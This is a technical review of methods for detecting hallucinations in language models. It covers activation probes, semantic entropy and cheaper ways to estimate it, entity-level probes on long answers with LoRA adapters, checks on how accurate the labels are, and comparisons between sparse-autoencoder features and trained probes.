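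Early prediction may transfer better than the results of Orgad and colleagues suggest. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train linear probes on three families of open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would answer correctly on a variety of other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' own stated confidence. This is compatible with the results of Orgad and colleagues, who also found transfer between tasks that rely on recalling facts. The models' "I don't know" replies correlated strongly with the probes' scores.

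### A probe that reads only the name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN that predicts what share of questions about an entity the model will answer correctly. It reads the last token of the entity's name in the sentence "This document describes [name]", without being given a question. KEEN is the supervised counterpart of an entity-recognition feature, which also reads the name. Its labels come from how much the model can say about the entity, and they include the half-known names that Ferrando and colleagues dropped.

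Gottesman and Geva generated about five questions on each of 3,472 entities from PopQA. They averaged the activations from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model, into one vector z. They predicted the model's accuracy as σ(θ·z) and trained the weights θ to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. The test entities did not appear in training.

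In six models of up to 13 billion parameters, the probe's predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with real accuracy, so the predictions account for roughly 34–46% of the variation between entities. The entity's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with real accuracy, so the probe does more than separate famous names from obscure ones.

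Some of the probe's success may come from recognizing the type of entity. Gottesman and Geva built another version that converts the activations into scores for words in the model's vocabulary and keeps only the 50 most useful words. Its correlations were 0.48 to 0.64. In one model, words such as "Senator" and "Players" raised the prediction, and the model was more accurate than average on a sample of entities that scored high on those words. A probe could therefore do fairly well by learning that the model tends to know about politicians and football clubs.

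Another KEEN experiment changed what a model had learned by training Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. Across 85 other entities, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, but the average score barely moved, going from 0.46 to 0.49.

The model still stored the facts about those 85, but its later layers had stopped producing them. When Gottesman and Geva copied the activations for each name from an intermediate layer to the second-last one, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. KEEN therefore seems to measure what a model has stored about an entity, which can be more than the model answers correctly.

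Gottesman and Geva acknowledge that KEEN, like any detector that uses only an entity's name, can't identify which facts about the entity the model lacks, such as which military academy Napoleon attended.

### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy from an earlier version by Kuhn and colleagues (2023). The idea is that a model will keep giving the same answer if it has learned a fact, but will give different answers if it is guessing. The method compares the answers' meanings because comparing their exact words would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) describe the method's three steps in *Semantic Entropy Probes*.

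1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A separate language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the clusters.

The second step puts two answers in the same cluster only if each entails the other. "He was born in Akron, Ohio" entails "He was born in Ohio", but not vice versa, so the two answers go into different clusters. Answers that differ only in detail can therefore count as disagreeing.

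For the third step, the simplest estimate uses only the number of answers in each cluster. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, write it as

H = −Σ (c_j / N) ln(c_j / N)

where N is the number of answers and c_j is the number in cluster j. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with seven answers meaning Canberra, two meaning Sydney and one meaning Melbourne. Then

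H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the only share is 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten have different meanings, the entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
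|---|---|---|
| 7 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.80 | Right |
| 7 Sydney, 2 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | 0.80 | Wrong |
| 10 Canberra | 0 | Right |
| 10 Sydney | 0 | Wrong |

The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula for semantic entropy, so swapping Canberra and Sydney doesn't change the score. A model that has learned a false association and repeats it every time scores zero, the same as a model that gives the correct answer every time. Drawing more samples would not expose the error, because the model would keep repeating it.

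Orgad and colleagues studied repeated errors by sampling 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. They labelled the model "consistently incorrect" on a question if it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Entropy isn't always low in this group, since the remaining answers can vary. Probes on the activations identified these questions with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across four models, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect from the activations too.

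An accuracy probe can still help with some of these questions, because it scores each answer separately. Orgad and colleagues used one to choose among the 30 answers to each question. Accuracy rose substantially on questions where the model usually repeated one error but also gave the right answer at least once. Semantic entropy can't be used to choose among the answers, because it gives the whole question a single score.

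### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Sampling ten answers to check one takes much more compute per question. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single greedy answer. To make the labels, they sampled ten more answers to each training question and computed their semantic entropy. The labels require no reference answers, so the probes can be trained on any set of questions.

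They turned the entropy into a binary label, high or low, so that they could use logistic regression and compare the result directly with accuracy probes. They chose the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance between each entropy and its group's average. For example, if four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.9, splitting them in the middle gives a total of 0.045 + 0.08 = 0.125. Putting only the first question in the low group gives about 1.39, and putting only the last in the high group gives 1.26. The middle split has the smallest total, so the last two questions are labeled "high". Dividing the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

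Kossen and colleagues read the activations at either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer before the end marker. For their main comparisons, they joined the activations from five neighbouring layers, choosing the layers that worked best for each kind of probe. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each, the semantic entropy probes used the last five layers, while the accuracy probes used layers near the middle.

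When applied after a short answer, the probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when applied before the answer. These figures measure how well the probes predict entropy, which is easier than predicting errors. Some are also inflated because one dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few different meanings, so a probe could score well just by detecting them.

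Another test gives better evidence that the probes respond to uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question, which reduced the average entropy of the model's answers from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although it was trained on questions without such passages.

The two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of semantic-entropy probes. On new datasets, the semantic-entropy probes did better throughout. For the results below, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others.

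| Model | Lead of semantic-entropy probes on new datasets (AUROC points ± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, two answer lengths | 7.9 ± 3.0 and 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

One explanation is that accuracy probes learn shortcuts specific to a dataset. If a model does well on a dataset's geography questions and badly on its film questions, a probe can score well by detecting the topic, but this may not help on other datasets. Kossen and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the outside world and on noisy grading. In support of this, their probes predicted entropy more accurately than accuracy probes predicted correctness.

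Training on a single dataset probably makes such shortcuts worse, so the gap might shrink with more varied training data. When a model confidently repeats an error, that error is labeled as low entropy in the training data for semantic-entropy probes, so even a perfect probe would not flag it. On new datasets, these probes also performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

### Cheaper estimates and a wider comparison

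Estimates of semantic entropy can also be wrong because ten answers are a small sample. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The true entropy is 0.33, but there is a 35% chance that all ten samples agree and the estimate is zero. With five samples, the chance is 59%.

Ciosek and colleagues reduce this problem by also using the probability the model assigned to each sampled answer. If the first answer had a probability of 0.9, all other meanings together can have at most 0.1, so even one sample greatly narrows the range of likely entropy values. Their method combines this limit with the cluster counts and draws more samples only for questions whose estimate is still too uncertain. It needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. A confidently repeated error still scores close to zero, because the method still estimates semantic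 entropy.

Detecting hallucinations may not require repeated sampling. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes a score that combines the model's average and highest per-token uncertainty in a single answer. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several samples.

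*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on answers that the models wrote themselves. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the comparison excludes abstentions. The table gives average AUROC over the paper's question-answering datasets. The accuracy probe is a small multilayer network based on Azaria and Mitchell's method, and perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that wrote it.

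| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy probe | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The probe also beat semantic entropy in Obeso and colleagues' test on long answers. But Li and colleagues' comparison favours the probe, because they trained and tested it on the same datasets. They computed semantic entropy from only five samples, and some of the datasets are multiple-choice, where grouping answers by meaning helps less. Semantic entropy also did worse than perplexity, which is stronger evidence against it because perplexity needs no training and only one answer.

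### Near-perfect scores on supplied answers

Some studies report much higher scores for probes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) compared linear probes with small multilayer networks, using the best layer for each, on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with less precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models.

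| Dataset | Linear probe | Multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 |
| HaluEval-QA (questions with a supporting passage) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

However, the datasets supplied both the true and the false answers, so none were written by the models being tested. Aiersilan ran each answer through the model and recorded the activations. A probe can then succeed by detecting any difference between the two sets of texts, including wording or length. This is a particular risk with HaluEval-QA, because its false answers come from other language models and may share a style.

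On HaluEval-QA, Aiersilan found that a simple measure of how widely the model spreads its attention reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 in the first layer. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer comes before most of the model's processing, so a superficial difference between the texts is also a plausible explanation.

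The 400 items in the synthetic dataset also come from only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and Aiersilan split the items at random into training and test sets. The same facts almost certainly appear in both, so a probe could reach a perfect score partly by memorizing them.

The study also found that detectors based on repeated sampling were close to chance, with a best AUROC of 0.541. These detectors score only the prompt, and the datasets generally pair each prompt with both a true and a false answer, so the score can't separate the two. Semantic entropy, which the study did not include, would have had the same problem. As Aiersilan acknowledges, the near-chance result reflects the design of the test and doesn't show that sampling works badly in general.

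The multilayer and linear probes never differed by more than 0.01. On two of the datasets both kinds were nearly perfect, which left almost no room for a difference. TruthfulQA is more informative, and the multilayer probes gained between 0 and 0.01 there. A linear probe therefore seems to be enough for supplied answers.

The results from Li and colleagues are less clear for answers that the models write themselves. They list one detector as a semantic-entropy probe but trained it on hallucination labels, which makes it a linear accuracy probe. It matched their multilayer probe on Llama 3.1 8B (both 0.81) and nearly did on Qwen3 14B (0.73 against 0.74), but scored well below it on Llama 3.2 3B (0.66 against 0.76) and Qwen3 8B (0.65 against 0.81). The two probes take different activations as input, so the extra layers may not explain the gaps.

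## Trained probes on long answers

A model asked for a biography or a legal history can write several paragraphs containing dozens of claims, some of them wrong. A useful detector has to identify the wrong ones, preferably while the model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to do this on five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and several later studies reuse their prompts, labels or probes.

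### Why the labels go on entities

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check nearly 77,000 long answers by the open model Gemma 3 12B. An average answer contained about 65 checkable claims. Gemini's web searches supported 42 of them, failed to support 15 and left 8 unsettled. Labeling the whole answer "hallucinated" would apply that label to the 42 supported claims as well as the 15 unsupported ones.

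If a single error is enough to label a long answer as hallucinated, nearly every answer will get that label. If each of 65 facts had only a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 96% of answers would contain at least one error. A more lenient standard can have the opposite effect, leaving few answers labeled as hallucinated. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses response-level labels, so the detector has to learn which tokens matter. In its training data, 872 of the 956 answers from Llama 3.1 8B counted as hallucinated, but only 35 of the 981 from Llama 3.3 70B did. A detector for the larger model would have very few positive examples to learn from.

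Fact-checking systems such as SAFE and FActScore rewrite the text as a list of short claims and look for evidence on each one. This is thorough, but a single sentence can yield tens of claims that each need several searches. The rewritten claims also no longer map to the specific tokens the model wrote, and a system can't extract a claim until the model finishes the sentence.

Obeso and colleagues chose to label entities because names, dates, numbers and citations appear word for word in the answer. Each label therefore applies to particular tokens, and a probe can flag an entity as the model writes it. They argue that labeling only entities misses few errors, since a wrong claim usually contains an entity that is invented or out of place.

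### From prompts to labelled tokens

Some of the prompts come from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues added LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. It has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about landmark US court cases. They used only famous cases because models often declined to discuss obscure ones, and a refusal contains almost nothing to label.

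Every prompt ends by asking for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible. This produces plenty of hallucinations to train on, probably more than ordinary questions would.

Claude Sonnet 4 then read each answer, picked out the entities, searched the web and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers instructed it to judge each entity in context, so "Akron" counts as an error if the sentence gives it as the birthplace of someone born elsewhere. Claude sometimes commented on text that was not in the answer, so the researchers discarded any entity they could not match to the original wording.

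They counted both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can get the same label as an invented one.

The training set contains roughly 22,000 long answers from the five models and 3,000 short answers to trivia questions. Labelling the long answers cost about $0.70 each, or about $15,000 in total. Running the finished probe costs almost nothing by comparison.

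### Training the probe

The probe is a logistic regression on each token's activations about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The span labelled as a hallucinated entity is often longer than the error, so the obvious training method, which gives every token in such a span the label 1 and every other token the label 0, can label correct tokens 1. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and the probe should not have to give "born" a high score.

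Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) · Σ over tokens of w_i · penalty(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ over entities of penalty(y_s, highest p_i in the entity)

Here p_i is the probe's score for token i, y_i is that token's label and y_s is the label of the whole entity. The penalty is the log loss used in logistic regression. The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because the many easy tokens between entities would otherwise dominate the sum.

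Suppose "born in 2002" is a hallucination and the probe gives its four tokens the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token penalties add up to 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, mostly because of the harmless words. The entity penalty uses only the highest score and is 0.11. If the date were correct, the same 0.9 would give an entity penalty of 2.30, so the probe can only keep the penalty low on correct entities by giving every token a low score.

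During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At the start, the token penalty gives the probe a steady signal from every token. Later, the entity penalty lets it rely mostly on the few tokens that reveal the error.

### Adapters and their side effects

A linear probe can only use information that the model's activations already present in a convenient form. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the model's own weights. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

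W′ = W + B·A

For example, if W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The researchers added adapters to every layer before the probe and trained them together with the probe to make the activations easier for it to classify.

The trouble is that the same activations also determine what the model writes. To limit the changes, the researchers added a second term to the training loss:

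L_total = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_reg

They tried two versions of L_reg, the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

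| Version | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no restraint | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Most of the published adapter results, including the main ones, come from the version in the third row, which makes the model's answers noticeably worse. At least for this model, the KL penalty removes almost all the damage and lowers AUROC by only 0.004, and the researchers recommend it for practical use.

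Some adapted models also became more cautious when the restraint was weak. One version of Llama 3.3 70B gave the wrong name for a football referee but immediately added that it could not confirm the name. This caution was observed only anecdotally, and only when the probe read the final layer.

### Detection results

The main tests used 1,000 LongFact prompts that were not in the training data. HealthBench adds medical questions, which the probes were not trained on, and MATH adds competition problems. Each cell in the table below gives AUROC followed by recall at a 10% false positive rate for Llama 3.3 70B.

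| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the token | 0.71 / 30% | 0.64 / 24% | 0.81 / 50% | 0.78 / 43% |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.71 / 30% | 0.65 / 24% | 0.84 / 55% | 0.69 / 32% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 39% | 0.60 / 26% | 0.81 / 55% | 0.79 / 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 / 65% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.86 / 69% |
| Adapter probe | 0.90 / 72% | 0.91 / 71% | 0.98 / 95% | 0.88 / 65% |

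On long answers, both probes perform far better than the methods that need no training. Their lead is at least as large on the unfamiliar medical questions as on LongFact. Adding adapters raises AUROC on every dataset, but on MATH the probe with adapters detects slightly fewer errors than the linear probe at a 10% false positive rate.

To compute semantic entropy on long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. This probably puts the method at a disadvantage. After "She also worked with", a continuation could correctly name any of several colleagues, so the meanings can vary widely even if all ten continuations are true.

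Results for Llama 3.1 8B on long answers were similar. On LongFact, its linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 and caught 59% of hallucinations, and its adapter probe reached 0.89 and caught 68%. The best untrained method, perplexity, reached 0.76. On the short answers of TriviaQA, however, a much simpler score, the entropy of the next token, beat the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.92, and caught 86% of wrong answers against 76%. On MATH, semantic entropy matched the linear probe at about 0.85. Only the adapter probe beat every untrained score on all four datasets.

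The TriviaQA results are easier to achieve than they look. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and dropped the harder questions, for which some answers were right and others wrong.

The MATH result is surprising because the problems have no named entities to check. The researchers scored each solution by its highest token score and tested whether this predicted a wrong final answer. Longer solutions have more chances to contain a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length could explain part of the result. But perplexity and next-token entropy did worse under the same rule, so length is unlikely to explain all of it.

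Probes for three other models were trained on only 2,000 labelled answers per model. On LongFact, the linear probes scored 0.82 (Gemma 2 9B), 0.84 (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 0.85 (Mistral Small 24B), and the adapter probes scored 0.87 to 0.89. The method therefore works with much less data than the main experiments used. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes performed about equally well on names, dates, organizations and other common entity types.

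Asking a model whether its own text contains a hallucination works much less well on long answers than on short ones. The researchers showed each Llama model a sentence from its own answer and asked it this question. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, where answers are short, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

At these error rates, in an answer with the mix of facts that Prasad and colleagues found, the 70B linear probe would raise about 14 correct alarms and 4 false ones, and miss 8 of the 22 unsupported or unsettled facts. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use, partly because stopping the model whenever a score is high also loses many correct answers.

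### Transfer to other kinds of text

Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B could be trained on short trivia answers, which are cheaper to label, and then used on long answers. On LongFact, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC below those trained on long answers, however many short answers they were trained on. On TriviaQA, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

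One likely reason is that a trivia answer always comes in the same place and the probe only has to classify it as right or wrong. A long answer mixes many kinds of facts, and each follows text that may itself contain errors. Training on long answers covers more of these situations.

Probes also work on text that a different model wrote. The researchers trained an adapter probe on each of the five models and then had each model read the others' answers. AUROC was usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own answers. This is hard to explain if the probe mainly detects a state that arises when a model invents something, because the reading model did not invent anything. The reading model could instead be comparing the text with what it has learned, or the probe could be detecting kinds of detail that are often wrong.

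Probes on larger models did better whichever model wrote the answers, possibly because larger models know more, though their adapters also had more parameters. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models. A small model may be unable to distinguish an obscure fact that a larger model got right from a fabrication.

Later work uses this kind of transfer to monitor models whose activations are not available. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a probe on one model to check answers from six others for statements that a supplied source text does not support. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.857 across the six models, and 0.896 when combined with another detector. When the study pooled all the answers, the combined detector's AUROC rose to 0.924. The six models' hallucination rates ranged from 9% to 56%, so a detector gains in the pooled test just by giving higher scores to answers from the less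 reliable models.

A detector that doesn't need activations from the model that wrote the answer may not need a probe either. *SIRIN* (2026) tested ways of marking the hallucinated parts of answers in PsiloQA, a public dataset with those parts labelled. The best probe on Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.760, measured character by character. Training Qwen3-4B itself to mark the errors gave 0.758, and the passages it marked had an average overlap of 69% with the labelled ones, against 61% for the best probe. The probe's main advantages here are that it takes little compute and needs fewer labels.

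Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to find errors in mathematical reasoning using only the text of a solution. They compared the tokens the detectors flagged with those that GPT-5 and o3 had marked as wrong in solutions by GPT-4o-mini. On four sets of problems, the smallest detector had F1 scores of 61 to 65, and the largest had scores of 64 to 69. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model without this training, scored 51 to 56. This task is harder than the one the probes had on MATH, because the detectors must find the faulty step and not just predict whether the final answer is wrong.

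### How accurate are the labels?

All the results on long answers depend on Claude's labels. Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in several ways. In one check, a person looked up 50 of the entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 92%.

They also planted errors in text they knew to be accurate. A language model reworded 100 passages from Wikipedia, then changed some facts, for example by altering a date or attributing a quotation to the wrong person. Claude caught 729 of the 904 planted errors, or 80.6%. It also wrongly rejected 15.8% of the entities it checked in the unchanged parts.

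Claude correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out to check, but it never picked out the text containing the other 175. The researchers tested the probes only on entities that Claude had picked out, so the published recall covers only the hallucinations among those entities. Recall for all hallucinations could be different.

The false rejections are more worrying. Suppose an answer set contains 100 entities, of which 20 are really hallucinated. If Claude rejects all 20 and also 13 of the 80 genuine ones, then 13 of its 33 "hallucinations" are in fact correct. A perfect detector would rank the 20 real ones above everything else but have no reason to rank the other 13 above the remaining correct entities. Its measured AUROC would be only about

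(20 × 1 + 13 × 0.5) / 33 ≈ 0.80

With 40 real hallucinations instead of 20, the limit would be about 0.90. Yet the adapter probe for the 70B model scored 0.90 on LongFact and 0.93 on LongFact++. Either Claude makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than it did on the reworded passages, or the probes have partly learned which genuine details Claude tends to reject. Obscure details are a likely candidate, since Claude was instructed to be sceptical of them.

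If the probes learned Claude's habits, their lead over the untrained methods on LongFact and HealthBench is somewhat exaggerated. TriviaQA and MATH don't have this problem, because their labels come from reference answers. The 70B probes also beat the untrained methods on those two datasets, so the labelling doesn't fully explain their advantage.

When Claude Opus 4, a stronger annotator, relabelled 224 of the test answers, the probes' AUROC rose by only about 0.01. But the original annotator comes from the same company, so the two may make the same mistakes.

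Labeling entities can also miss false statements that connect real things incorrectly, where no single name or date is wrong. One of the researchers' examples is a treaty that was "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and Jackson are both real, but the connection between them may be false. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, so the training data includes some errors of this type. But the median marked span is only 5 tokens long, and the researchers did not measure how many false connections the labels or the probes miss.

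### Tests by other groups

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained probes for Qwen 2.5 7B on the published LongFact labels. At a 10% false positive rate, a linear probe detected 69% of hallucinations and a small multilayer network detected 70%. Obeso and colleagues reported 54% for a linear probe on the same model, but the figures are not directly comparable because Liang and Wang scored tokens instead of whole entities. Liang and Wang's AUROC values are also doubtful because they are identical to the accuracy values in every row of the results.

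Prasad and colleagues did a closer replication. Their probe for Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had already marked. When a second probe had to find the entities while the model was writing, the first probe caught only 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of its alarms were correct.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results. It tests the published adapter probe for Llama 3.1 8B on six other groups' datasets, using the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the answers improves as one discards those with the worst scores. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. The "same-dataset" and "other-dataset" probes in the table are small multilayer networks that Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained on 1,800 answers.

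| Score | TriviaQA | Average of three short-answer sets | Average of three longer-answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published adapter probe | 0.37 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Same-dataset probe | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Other-dataset probe | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the whole answer, no training | 0.69 | 0.57 | −0.01 |

The TriviaQA result is disappointing because the published probe was trained on TriviaQA questions and still did much worse than the probability the model gave its own answer. The original test left out questions with mixed results, which may explain much of the difference.

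The longer answers are a poor test of entity detection. They average only 37.5 words, and two of the three datasets consist of news summaries, which are judged on whether they fit the article. Stacey and colleagues also treated each answer as one entity, so a single high score in it determined the result. A probe could find every invented name and still rank whole summaries badly.

Here too, a probe's score can depend on how the answers are graded. For their main results, Stacey and colleagues used AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference. On the medical dataset PubMedQA, they also trained a probe on grades from GPT-5. That probe scored 0.69 when GPT-5 graded the test answers and −0.08 when AlignScore did. The two graders evidently measure different things, so a near-zero score on longer answers may partly reflect the choice of grader.

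Their other experiments suggest that reading an earlier layer might make the long-answer probes more reliable on unfamiliar text. When they trained probes only on other kinds of tasks, those that read a middle layer had an average ratio of 0.20 across six models, compared with 0.05 for the last layer. The two were almost equal on familiar data, so a researcher who chooses a layer by its score on such data could easily miss the difference. The probes of Obeso and colleagues read close to the end of the model, whereas Liang and Wang's search found layer 22 of 32 to be best for Llama 3.1 8B.

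## Tests that run both kinds of detector on the same data

Studies of entity-recognition features and studies of long-text probes use different models, questions and labels, so their published scores can't show which detector works better. Some studies run a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a probe on the same data, but most of these combine many SAE features into one classifier, which is a different detector from a single entity-recognition feature.

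### One feature, many features or none

"SAE detection" can mean using a single feature's activation as the score, as Ferrando and colleagues do, or using an SAE classifier, which is trained on the activations of many features. Both are usually tested alongside a raw probe, which uses the model's activations directly.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports how well all three detectors predict when GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, will fail to work out who receives an object in a sentence about two people. These failures aren't hallucinations, but the results show how much the detectors' performance can differ.

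| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 SAE feature | 0.839 |
| 10 SAE features | 0.837 |
| 50 SAE features | 0.920 |
| 100 SAE features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The SAE classifier's score of 0.93 is 0.09 higher than the single feature's, so reporting only "0.93 with an SAE" would overstate how well the single feature performs. Unsurprisingly, the classifier also does no better than the raw probe. Feature scores are themselves weighted sums of the raw activations, so a linear classifier on 100 of them is mostly another weighted sum, with weights learned from the labels. In this respect the SAE classifier is closer to a trained probe than to an entity-recognition feature, and its score is weak evidence of how well one feature performs.

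### Fifty invented names

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and colleagues tested a single feature alongside a probe. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions. Half were about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and half were matching questions about real things. They then tried six ways of telling the two groups apart.

| Detector | Where it reads | Result |
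|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Layer 5 and later | AUROC 1.000 |
| One attention head | Layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Entropy of the five likeliest next tokens | Layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One SAE feature | Layer 22 | Active on 88% of invented names and 0% of real ones |
| One neuron | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| Length (norm) of the input embedding | Before the first layer | 83% accuracy |

The feature's 88% is the share of invented names on which it is active, so it isn't directly comparable to the neuron's 88% accuracy. A feature that is active on 44 of 50 invented names and on none of the real ones classifies 94 of 100 questions correctly, which makes it more accurate than the neuron. Its AUROC would also be 0.94, because those 44 names score higher than every real name and the other six tie with the real names (0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5). The probe's AUROC is therefore about 0.06 higher than the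 feature's.

The last row shows that this test is easy, because a detector could do well by responding to odd spelling. A model begins by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so its length can't reflect whether the model has learned anything about the full name. Yet a cut-off on that length sorts 83 of the 100 questions correctly, where guessing would get 50. Invented names tend to break into unusual fragments ("Norlandia" starts with "Nor"), while a name like "France" is common enough to have its own token.

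The probe's perfect score at layer 5 of 26 also fits this explanation. Ferrando and colleagues chose their recognition features using real names, and those features come later in the same model, at layers 13 and 15. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained probes at the last token of the name to separate real from synthetic entities in models of several sizes. Those probes worked best just before the middle layer.

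Galeone and colleagues reply that the attention head also distinguishes obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two groups look alike on the surface. This is better evidence that the head detects familiarity. But a name that appears often in training text is also more likely to have its own tokens, so the effects of spelling and familiarity are hard to separate even among real names.

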